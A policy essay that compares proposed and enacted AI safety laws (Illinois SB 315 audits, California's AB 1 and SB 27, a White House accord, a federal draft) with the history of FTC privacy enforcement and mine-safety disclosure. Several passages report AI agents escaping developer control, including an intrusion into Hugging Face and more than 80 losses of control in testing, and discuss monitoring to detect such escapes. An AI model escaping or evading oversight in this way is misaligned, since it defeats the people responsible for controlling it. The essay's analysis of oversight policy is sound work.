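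The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must begin filing a yearly statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact. The duty to write and follow a framework starts on 1 January 2028, as do the audits.

### How the Illinois audit works

Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety.

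The developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Illinois doesn't license these auditors or require companies to rotate them.

The auditor can see whatever the work reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for files that could help somebody steal a model, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding later.

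The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for more can get only a redacted report under the audit clause, so they would probably need a subpoena to see the rest.

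A bad finding carries no penalty of its own, and the company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general could sue over the breach the auditor found, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalties. A rich company that feared an embarrassing report could easily afford the fine, although the missing report would be obvious.

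### Does the auditor judge the framework?

Illinois requires an adherence audit, in which the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". This covers more than the company's own promises. A company also fails if its framework omits one of the ten topics, if it doesn't publish a required report, or if it misleads people about catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), an earlier bill from the same House sponsor, Daniel Didech, would have had the auditor assess only whether the developer had complied with its own protocol.

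SB 1047's audit would have gone further than the Illinois audit because the section it covered included a duty of reasonable care, which the Illinois section lacks. If legislators added such a duty to the Illinois section, the existing audit clause would cover it.

The assessment of internal controls comes closest to an adequacy audit. The auditor must examine, among other things, whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power. This tests how well the company can keep its promises, but not whether those promises are adequate. The table compares the Illinois audit with a hypothetical adequacy audit.

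| What the company does | Illinois audit | Adequacy audit |
|---|---|---|
| Promises outside biologists two weeks with a model and gives them three days | Material deviation | Depends on whether three days was enough |
| Promises tests "by methods staff consider suitable" and runs one short quiz | Compliance | The test is too weak |
| Finds a serious danger and accepts it, as its framework allows | Compliance | The framework accepts too much risk |
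| Appoints a risk officer who has no power to delay a release | Criticism of internal controls | The same criticism, and probably a demand for change |

A strict auditor might still push a company towards clearer promises. Accountants' standards for checking such claims call for objective, measurable criteria, and "mitigations as appropriate" is neither objective nor measurable. An auditor could refuse to certify compliance with a phrase like that. The company might then make a precise promise to do very little, or find a less strict auditor.

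The audit would help most in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. An outside auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards applied, using evidence about internal use that the Midas Project lacked. The decision might have come months after the release.

Supporters of SB 315 describe it fairly modestly. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for it, said it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. That is accurate, though a clean audit could mislead people who take it as a finding that the model is safe. At the signing, Didech made a broader comparison with cars, electricity and air travel, and said government had responded to them by building safeguards, the Daily Herald reports. But aircraft have to meet standards that their manufacturers didn't write, and the Illinois law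 sets no such standards for AI models.

### Five proposals, from loosest to tightest

Since August 2026, companies and officials have proposed taking particular decisions away from developers. The table lists the most important decision in each proposal and the proposal's status in early December.

| Proposal | What a developer could no longer decide for itself | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to California | Whether to monitor a model while it is still in development | A public request from August |
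| White House accord | Whether to have an outside auditor | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December |
| Dario Amodei's outline | How soon a much stronger model may help to build the next one | An outline for legislation |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Who inspects the company | In the California Assembly since 7 December |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) | How to divide its computing power | In the California Senate since 7 December |

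### Monitoring during development

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted a duty to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

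The request addresses a real gap, because OpenAI learned of its models' attack from the victim, but its value would depend on the wording. A company could claim to monitor its models while keeping logs that nobody reads until the following week. A duty to detect an escape within an hour and have someone able to stop the model would be much harder to satisfy without effective monitoring.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made the same point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". In August, OpenAI said its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused delays.

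The advantage a monitoring duty gives large companies depends on how much of its cost is fixed. Suppose monitoring takes $20 million a year in staff and software, plus 3 per cent of the computing budget. A company that spends $1 billion on computing pays $50 million, or 5 per cent of that budget. One that spends $100 million pays $23 million, or 23 per cent. The difference in percentages comes from the fixed $20 million, so shared monitoring tools would reduce the burden on smaller companies more than a lower standard would.

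An exemption for small companies would protect competition better, but it would leave out a company with a dangerous model and little revenue. Kimura himself thought the rules might favour OpenAI and still be necessary. OpenAI's motives for requesting a monitoring duty are open to suspicion after the intrusion, but the duty would have the same effect regardless.

### Auditors by the end of the year

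The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

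Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors a month before they know what the standards are. Depending on the requirements, the auditors might check each company against a common minimum, which would go beyond the Illinois audit, or check whether each company has followed its own procedures.

The accord could have auditors working a year before Illinois requires them, and it avoids a long fight over legislation. But a company can decline to join or stop cooperating, and the least careful developer has the most reason to do so. Publicity may make refusing or withdrawing embarrassing for these six companies, particularly while they need the administration's goodwill, but it would have less effect on a developer that doesn't need it.

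Illinois lets companies comply with SB 315 by following federal law or guidance if the state finds it at least substantially equivalent, and if it *requires* independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting. A voluntary accord would have trouble meeting the second condition.

### A compulsory wait between models

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a much more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't support a general pause.

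The wait would give people time to find faults in a model before it influences its successor. It would set research back by less than its full length, because the company could keep working with the older model. Suppose the older model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 75-day wait, the company would complete 112.5 days' worth of unaided research instead of 150. It would then need about 19 days with the new model to make up the difference. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the setback would be about 64 days, so the rule would slow a company most when AI was speeding up its research the most.

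A developer could try to avoid the wait by advancing in smaller steps. If "much stronger" meant twice as capable on some agreed scale, three successive improvements of 30 per cent would more than double a model's capability, but none would trigger the rule. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait, but they would still need a scale that companies couldn't game.

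David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic could bear the costs of testing and inspection more easily than a new company could. Its experts might also help write the tests, which would give it an advantage over competitors with different methods.

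The charge of regulatory capture applies less well to the wait. A rule about much stronger models restricts the companies that have them, including Anthropic, and gives the companies behind them time to catch up. A government power to block training would also first affect whoever is training the most capable system. Legislators worried about capture can keep companies out of decisions about thresholds and choose the evaluators themselves.

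Anthropic's history also gives a less suspicious explanation. When it dropped its promise to pause, it objected to stopping alone, and a law that applied to every competitor would remove that objection. The same law would relieve Anthropic of a competitive disadvantage, so both principle and self-interest are reasons to support it, and outsiders can't easily tell which motivates the company.

### Inspectors whom the state chooses

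California's legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, the first day of their new two-year session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would revise SB 53 directly. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises its main provisions:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
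- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.
- They would have to report a wider range of incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

The Wall Street Journal reported that officials could also stop a developer from training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). SB 53 does not give California that power.

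State-assigned evaluators would remove the main weakness in the Illinois audit, because a company couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. They would also be present all year. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have acted on the signs of escaping agents that California says the company missed or ignored. But evaluators who work beside the same staff every day can become sympathetic to them, which is partly why American bank supervisors rotate their resident examiners.

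AB 1 would also change who counts as a large developer, applying its strongest duties to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test leaves out. The sponsor also uses the threshold to answer the objection about incumbents, arguing that a company with that budget has "the resources to meet" the requirements. This argument is convincing about the cost of an evaluator's visit but less so about delays, which hurt a company more when it has only one product and is running out of money.

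The bill's effect on a weak framework is less certain. The evaluators would make it harder to hide a poor test or call an incident minor. But Bauer-Kahan's summary gives no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back in ordinary circumstances. Without such a threshold, a company could assess a danger honestly, accept it and proceed, unless the danger was urgent enough for an emergency order. A ban on unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, would address that case more directly.

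Another of the December proposals would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). A threat of prosecution would get executives' attention more reliably than a $1 million fine, but it could also make them reluctant to investigate or admit an escape. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and a company whose managers faced prison would have a strong reason not to record such incidents. Immunity for prompt reports would reduce that problem.

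### Limits on computing power

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most prescriptive of these proposals. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable AI models. Becker told Focal News that the resulting growth in capabilities could "blow through our ability to control it". Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill's restrictions as "speed limits".

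California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make large developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could set limits, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risks.

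These duties leave much less room for vague drafting. A company can't report that it spent an "appropriate" share of its computing time on safety. It could still relabel other work as safety work, much as carmakers turned large cars into light trucks to get a laxer fuel standard. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety, product development, or research towards a stronger model. The verifiers would need clear definitions and enough technical knowledge to apply them. A large safety budget also doesn't guarantee good safety work.

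Critics usually object that fixed numbers go out of date quickly. SB 27 tries to address this by having the Office of Emergency Services adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). In Anthropic's example of normal progress, a company's computing power and its algorithms' efficiency each triple in a year. Under a hypothetical fixed cap of 20 per cent, the effective computing power for self-improvement could then grow ninefold in that year. To hold it constant, the office would have to cut the cap to about 11.5 per cent after one quarter and 2.2 per cent after a year.

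California might not want to hold it constant, but the example shows how much an agency would have to do to keep even an adjustable number meaningful. SB 27 would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options before the office acted. Those steps would protect companies from arbitrary limits, but they could also make a quarterly schedule hard to keep, particularly if companies challenged the findings in court.

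The risk of becoming outdated is a weaker objection to the bill's reporting duty and to emergency shutdown plans, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists in a legislative package from the same day. After several generations of models, a state will probably still want to know how companies use their computers and whether anybody can switch a model off. KTVU also lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Legislators wouldn't have to adjust it every quarter, but they would have to decide exactly what it covered and when it should end.

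The incumbency objection is also weaker here. Focal News reports that SB 27 is aimed at the five fastest-moving AI companies, so it would restrain the leaders and leave smaller competitors alone. The opposite risk is that a less careful company in sixth place could catch up while the leaders were under a cap, so the state would have to add fast followers to the list promptly. Companies might also argue that California can't control research in data centres in other states.

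Neither bill is close to becoming law. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to Data Governance Signal, which cites the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Focal News reports that Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new rules, but that doesn't commit Becerra to these two bills. SB 1047 passed but was vetoed, and SB 53 and RAISE lost many of their stricter clauses before they became law.

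### Federal law might replace the states' rules

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, adds that companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. That would make a regulator's job easier than under SB 1047, which would have required the state to prove that a company's precautions were unreasonable.

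That federal law would be stricter on a developer with a weak framework than any of the three state laws enacted so far. People who want a legal minimum might reasonably give up the states' transparency laws in exchange for it. The exchange would be bad if negotiators removed the duty of care, much as happened with RAISE, but kept the override of state laws. Illinois's first audits aren't due until 2028, so Congress could also cancel them before anyone learned whether they worked.

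Supporters of a federal law point to the cost of complying with different state laws, which Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork". The problem is small so far because the three state laws share a template. It would grow if California alone adopted embedded evaluators and computing caps. Most of the extra rules would add duties without contradicting those in other states, so a company could obey them all at some expense.

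The states reply that they can't wait for Congress. Irene Liu, who directs Stanford Law School's AI Initiative, told Focal News that California felt a need to act "especially because the federal government is not taking any steps". Her statement leaves out the Senate talks and a bipartisan House outline from November, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), though neither has produced a law.

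### Did disclosure lead to these proposals?

The order of events suggests that the audits and the stricter proposals had different causes. Didech introduced his first audit bill in February 2025, before SB 53 became law, though the law's early disclosures might have encouraged the later audit bills. In June 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described two California bills on standards for outside assessments, and SB 315 reached Governor Pritzker that same month. All of this happened before the Hugging Face intrusion.

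The proposals for monitoring, emergency orders and limits on self-improvement came after the intrusion. OpenAI made its request a month later. Bauer-Kahan's office cites the attack by name in its case for AB 1. Rozen reports that alarm in Washington grew in September after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly explained his resignation. In October, California legislators questioned company executives at a hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

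Disclosure still mattered, because legislators can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. But news of the intrusion didn't come through SB 53. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that accountability "cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information".

Supporters of California's "trust but verify" approach expected mandatory disclosure to produce evidence for firmer rules. In this case, most of the evidence came from a public failure, and SB 53 contributed mainly by not requiring a report. SB 53 did make the next bill easier to write, because AB 1 can widen an existing definition of an incident and give new powers to an office that already receives the reports. SB 1047 had no such system to build on.

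## Privacy policies: enforcing what companies say about themselves

California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, passed two decades before SB 53, similarly required websites to publish a policy and follow it, but let them decide how much privacy to offer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, was already using a federal statute against companies that broke their privacy promises. It later used the same statute in cases that did not depend on a company's promises.

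### A law that let websites write their own rules

The original act, reproduced in Justia's *2007 California Business and Professions Code Chapter 22. Internet Privacy Requirements* (2007), took effect in July 2004 and covered commercial sites that collected personal information about Californians. A policy had to give its effective date, list the kinds of information the site collected and the kinds of third parties that might receive it, and explain how the site would announce material changes to the policy. The act didn't require sites to let people review their data, but a site that did had to describe the process in its policy.

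A site could therefore comply by writing "We collect your name, address and purchases, and may share them with any business that pays us." Even a site that broke its promises violated the act only if it did so knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53 is stricter on this point, because its penalty for breaking a framework has no such condition. California later added to the required disclosures. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025) gives the current text, which requires a site to disclose whether other companies may track its visitors across different websites but lets it keep allowing the tracking.

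Customers had little success enforcing privacy policies as contracts. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, describe passengers who sued airlines for giving their records to the federal government after the attacks of September 2001. The suits failed, mainly because the passengers couldn't show damages. One court also doubted that broad statements of company policy were contracts at all, and noted that the passengers hadn't claimed to have read the policy. A member of the public who sued an AI developer for skipping a promised test would face the same problems if the model hadn't harmed anyone.

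That left the FTC, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. When the FTC took up online privacy in the 1990s, it encouraged companies to write their own rules and relied mostly on its power over deception to enforce them. As Solove and Hartzog point out, the FTC therefore seemed to have nothing to enforce against a company that made no promises.

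### GeoCities: a more honest policy

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than 1.8 million members. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998), the company told members that "we will NEVER give your personal information to anyone without your permission". The FTC alleged that GeoCities nevertheless sold, rented or disclosed members' information, including children's, to outsiders who used it for marketing.

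GeoCities made that promise in a September 1997 newsletter apologising for "confusion" over some marketing emails, so members had probably noticed a problem almost a year before the FTC acted. Dozens of FTC lawyers also spent two weeks in the spring of 1998 searching the web for privacy problems, according to Internet News' *FTC Likely to Step In on Privacy Issues* (1998).

The FTC announced a settlement that August. GeoCities had to post a clear privacy notice, let members have their data deleted, and obtain parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, but each later violation of the order could cost it $11,000.

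After the settlement, GeoCities could continue much of its old data sharing as long as it described the practice accurately. McCarthy's 1998 open letter, *Is TRUSTe Trustworthy?*, quotes an FTC attorney as saying that the agency was "not trying to tell them what their privacy policies ought to be". It also quotes a New York Times report on the company's new policy, which disclosed that GeoCities released members' names, addresses, interests and occupations if they had chosen to receive promotions. The sign-up form that the FTC investigated had selected that option by default.

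TRUSTe, a private organisation that issued privacy seals, hadn't exposed the problem either. It had certified GeoCities' privacy statement as accurate, and McCarthy complained that it said nothing throughout the FTC's investigation. He added that one of TRUSTe's sponsors had the same parent company as GeoCities. Illinois bars an AI auditor and a developer from having financial interests in each other, but that rule might not cover such an indirect connection.

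The requirement for parental consent went beyond enforcing honesty, because it applied regardless of what GeoCities promised. Commissioner Orson Swindle supported it as a remedy in this case but, according to the FTC, warned that he wouldn't necessarily support imposing it on other sites. By the time the order became final in early 1999, Congress had passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which made parental consent a general rule for sites that collect information from young children.

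### Snapchat: what "reasonable" security requires

Snapchat promised that photos and videos would disappear forever when a timer ran out. The FTC's *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc.* lists several ways a recipient could keep them, such as by opening them in another company's app, which ignored the timer. Snapchat also said it didn't track users' locations, but its Android app sent location data to an analytics company. When users looked for friends, the app copied the names and numbers in their address books without telling them.

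Outsiders found the flaws in Snapchat's disappearing messages. A security researcher warned the company in June 2012 that saving them would be easy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Snapchat's woes escalate with complaint to FTC* describes a YouTube user who said he had needed only a few minutes to find a "deleted" video on his iPhone. On 16 May 2013 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the FTC, according to Arnold & Porter's *Complaint to FTC* (2013).

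That month, Snapchat stopped making the claims on Apple's app store that the FTC later challenged. It stopped making them on Google's in June, but didn't encrypt the videos until October. The timing suggests that public criticism changed what Snapchat said faster than it changed the product, although fixing software takes longer than editing a web page.

The FTC announced a settlement with Snapchat in May 2014 and approved the final order that December. The order banned misleading privacy claims and required a comprehensive privacy programme, which an independent professional would monitor for 20 years. Snapchat paid no fine, but each later violation of the order could cost it up to $16,000.

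For AI law, the most useful part of the Snapchat case is how the FTC handled a vague promise. In its policy, Snapchat first claimed "the best security practices", then "reasonable steps", and later "reasonable measures". The FTC treated all three versions as promises of reasonable security and compared Snapchat's conduct with "common and readily available methods", such as sending a text message to check that a phone number belonged to the person registering it. Snapchat had also failed to limit automated requests properly, which let attackers match 4.6 million usernames to phone numbers.

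A court could likewise judge an AI developer's promise of "reasonable safeguards" by comparing its safeguards with those of its competitors. But a careful lawyer could avoid that comparison by having the company promise "the safeguards that senior staff consider warranted", which gives a judge no outside standard to apply. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards falls between the two, and the attorney general could reasonably argue that it means more than whatever the company chooses.

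### Facebook: breaking the order

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. One change, in December 2009, had exposed users' friend lists. Users could see the effect, and EPIC and other groups complained to the FTC that month.

The resulting order became final in August 2012 and carried no fine. Its main terms barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices or how far it shared personal information, and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*.

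In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their information. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

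The new FTC order also required Facebook to restructure how it managed privacy, starting with the board, and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally. MPR News' *FTC fines Facebook $5B, adds oversight for privacy mishaps* (2019) reports that a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties.

Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue. At $16,000 per violation, the rate that applied to Snapchat, that would represent 312,500 violations, a small number for a service with billions of users. SB 53, by contrast, imposes a small fine for the first broken promise but no court order afterwards. Facebook couldn't rewrite its order, but a developer under SB 53 could pay the fine and then weaken its framework.

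The 2012 order didn't prevent the second breach. It required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years, and the accounting firm PwC found the company's controls effective for February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misused data. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the 2019 settlement as well, which Meta disputed. Large penalties and outside assessors gave Facebook more reason to keep its promises, but evidently didn't ensure that it kept them.

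### From kept promises to a minimum standard

Solove and Hartzog argue that critics underestimated the FTC by thinking it only made companies keep their promises. Its settlements worked like case law. Privacy lawyers studied each one to learn what the agency would object to next, and general duties became more specific as the FTC applied them. The table shows how the FTC came to rely less on companies' promises in its data security cases.

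| Year | Company | Relevant promise | What the FTC compared its conduct with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | GeoCities | Never to share data without permission | The promise itself |
| 2003 | Guess, a clothing company | To protect customers' data | Simple defences against well-known attacks |
| 2005 | BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer | None that the FTC relied on | Reasonable security |
| 2010 | Dave & Buster's, a restaurant chain | None that the FTC relied on | Readily available measures, such as firewalls |

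Between Guess and BJ's Wholesale, the FTC moved from alleging deception to alleging unfairness, so its complaint no longer depended on anything the retailer had said. This change matters most for a company willing to promise little. By 2014 the FTC's complaints amounted to a detailed list of bad security practices, including storing data unencrypted, using common passwords, keeping data for no reason and failing to fix known flaws. The list closely resembled the federal security rule for health data.

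The FTC also became less tolerant of statements that were technically true. Path, a social app, said it collected information "such as" a user's internet address and browser type. It also collected the contacts on users' phones. "Such as" meant the list was not complete, but in 2013 the FTC treated the description as misleading because the examples gave users no idea that Path collected their contacts. An AI developer that published its reassuring test results but not its alarming ones might face a similar argument under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

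In another case, after Gateway Learning changed its privacy policy, the FTC required it to get customers' consent before applying material changes to data they had already provided under the old terms. Nobody has an equivalent claim when an AI developer weakens its framework, because the people at risk gave the developer nothing in exchange for its promise.

Wyndham, a hotel group, challenged the FTC's power to bring cases over unfair data security practices. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, exposing more than 619,000 payment cards and causing $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). A federal appeals court ruled unanimously for the FTC in August 2015, holding that the agency could bring such cases without first writing rules on the security it expected.

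The ruling allowed the case to proceed but didn't decide whether the FTC's allegations were true. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the court compared Wyndham's alleged practices with its stated security policies, so the company's promises played a part even in a case about unfairness.

Critics complained that companies had to guess what the FTC would consider unfair. Solove and Hartzog reply that judges have always made general duties more specific case by case, and quote David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer bureau, who called many of the lapses "egregious by any measure". That reply is persuasive about companies that ignored basic precautions, but less so where experts disagree about good practice. Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that the FTC had set no specific standard on the most disputed privacy questions, such as how companies should use data.

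### Vague policies and absent readers

Solove and Hartzog write that privacy policies grew vaguer, if anything, as enforcement increased, because lawyers avoided language that would commit companies to specifics. They give no figures for this, but a law that punishes broken promises would encourage such vagueness.

Research also shows that most consumers neither read nor understand privacy policies. In a 2005 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, which Solove and Hartzog cite, 75 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information with other websites and companies. A policy apparently reassured people whatever it contained. That undermines the hope that customers will reward better policies, and suggests that some could mistake an AI developer's framework for proof that its models are safe.

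In 2018, 15 years after passing a law that required privacy policies, California passed one that gave people rights that don't depend on a company's policy. The 2018 statute, which voters expanded in 2020, lets people find out what information a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The findings of the 2020 measure, in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Annotated Text*, list the 2003 act among earlier safeguards but add that consumers still had no right to learn what a business had collected or to stop it selling the information. The group campaigned for the measure, so the findings aren't a neutral assessment, but they describe the old law correctly.

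### Applying the history to AI frameworks

AI safety frameworks are read more carefully than privacy policies. Only a few companies publish them, so researchers at SaferAI could compare 12 companies in a single study. A watchdog can read every relevant document when a new model comes out, as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. SB 53 also bans misleading statements without requiring proof that they were likely to affect consumers' decisions. The FTC has to show this for deceptive claims, which is difficult when hardly anybody read them.

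An AI company's breaches are harder to see, however. GeoCities' members received the marketing emails, and Snapchat's users could search their own phones for deleted videos, but an AI company's customers can't check whether it ran a promised test.

The small number of companies also limits how quickly the law can develop. The FTC had brought just over 170 privacy complaints by early 2014, and it developed its security standards by responding to repeated, mostly modest harms. If California brought two cases a year against AI developers, it would need about 85 years to match that total. It also can't wait for several catastrophes to learn which precautions are reasonable, so it will have to learn from near misses such as the Hugging Face intrusion. That makes SB 53's narrow reporting rules a more serious weakness.

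The federal unfairness test only partly fits AI. People can't avoid an engineered pandemic by choosing a different chatbot, so a dangerous release would easily meet the condition that the injury not be reasonably avoidable. But the FTC would also have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury. A 1 per cent chance of mass deaths is an enormous risk, yet a company could argue that such an injury is unlikely. The FTC could reply that a significant risk of serious harm is enough, which has long been its policy on unfairness.

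SB 53 contains no unfairness standard of its own, but California's attorney general has one elsewhere. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each word could be useful:

- "Fraudulent" covers claims that are likely to deceive the public.
- "Unlawful" lets the state borrow violations of other statutes, so a broken framework might support the court order that SB 53 doesn't provide.
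- "Unfair" could reach a developer that keeps every promise in a weak framework, much as the FTC reached BJ's Wholesale.

A developer would object that the Legislature chose not to set a safety standard in SB 53 and that a judge shouldn't impose one through a general law. That argument has some force but probably wouldn't end the case. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 permits a company to write its own framework, but it doesn't state that following a weak one is fair. The state would still have to persuade a court that the conduct was unfair, and California's courts have used several tests for unfairness in consumer cases.

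Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law reach only $2,500 per violation. The total can be large when a company deceives a million customers, but a skipped safety test has no obvious victims to count. Against a rich developer, the power to order changes would matter more than the penalties.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is the first major chance to test this approach on a frontier developer. If the state wins its unfairness claim, developers could face a minimum standard that they can't lower by rewriting their frameworks. The FTC took seven years to get from its GeoCities case to its BJ's Wholesale case, and another ten to win the appeal against Wyndham.

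## Measured effects of disclosure and of mandated plans in other industries

The privacy cases include no comparison with similar companies outside the rules, so they don't show how much publication or enforcement changed the average company. Researchers have made that comparison for mines, factories and power plants, where a new rule covered only some sites.

### Old mine-safety records, new readers

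The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a financial law, also requires listed companies that own American mines to include safety records in their reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. These records cover injuries and citations, which inspectors issue when a mine breaks a federal safety rule. A company must also make a separate filing whenever it receives an "imminent danger order", a sign of a particularly serious breach. All this information was already public on a government website.

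Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. Both groups' records were already public, so the researchers could measure what the filings added. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where three of the four researchers worked, reports that the new filings reduced citations by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Productivity fell by 0.9 per cent relative to privately held mines.

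The productivity loss makes the safety gains more believable, because a company that only hid its injuries would have no reason to produce less. Managers also can't reduce citations by filling in forms differently, because inspectors write them.

The filings seem to have mattered because they reached investors. Few investors had looked at the government website or could easily make sense of it, but they routinely read SEC filings. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $14 million, or 14 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

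The main weakness of comparing listed and private mining companies is that they may have faced different pressures at the time. Dodd-Frank became law a few months after an explosion killed 29 workers at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a listed company. Other listed owners might have become more careful even without the new filings. The investors' reactions make it more likely that the filings contributed, but don't prove that falling share prices caused the safety improvements.

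The mines also had to meet detailed federal safety rules, which inspectors enforced. Investors who saw a citation knew that an official had found a violation. Disclosure therefore strengthened an existing conduct law, whereas under SB 53 investors read mostly the company's own account of its safety.

### What publishing pollution figures achieved

A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of the chemicals that American industrial plants release. Manufacturers that made or used more than a threshold amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report their releases every year. The list later grew to more than 600.

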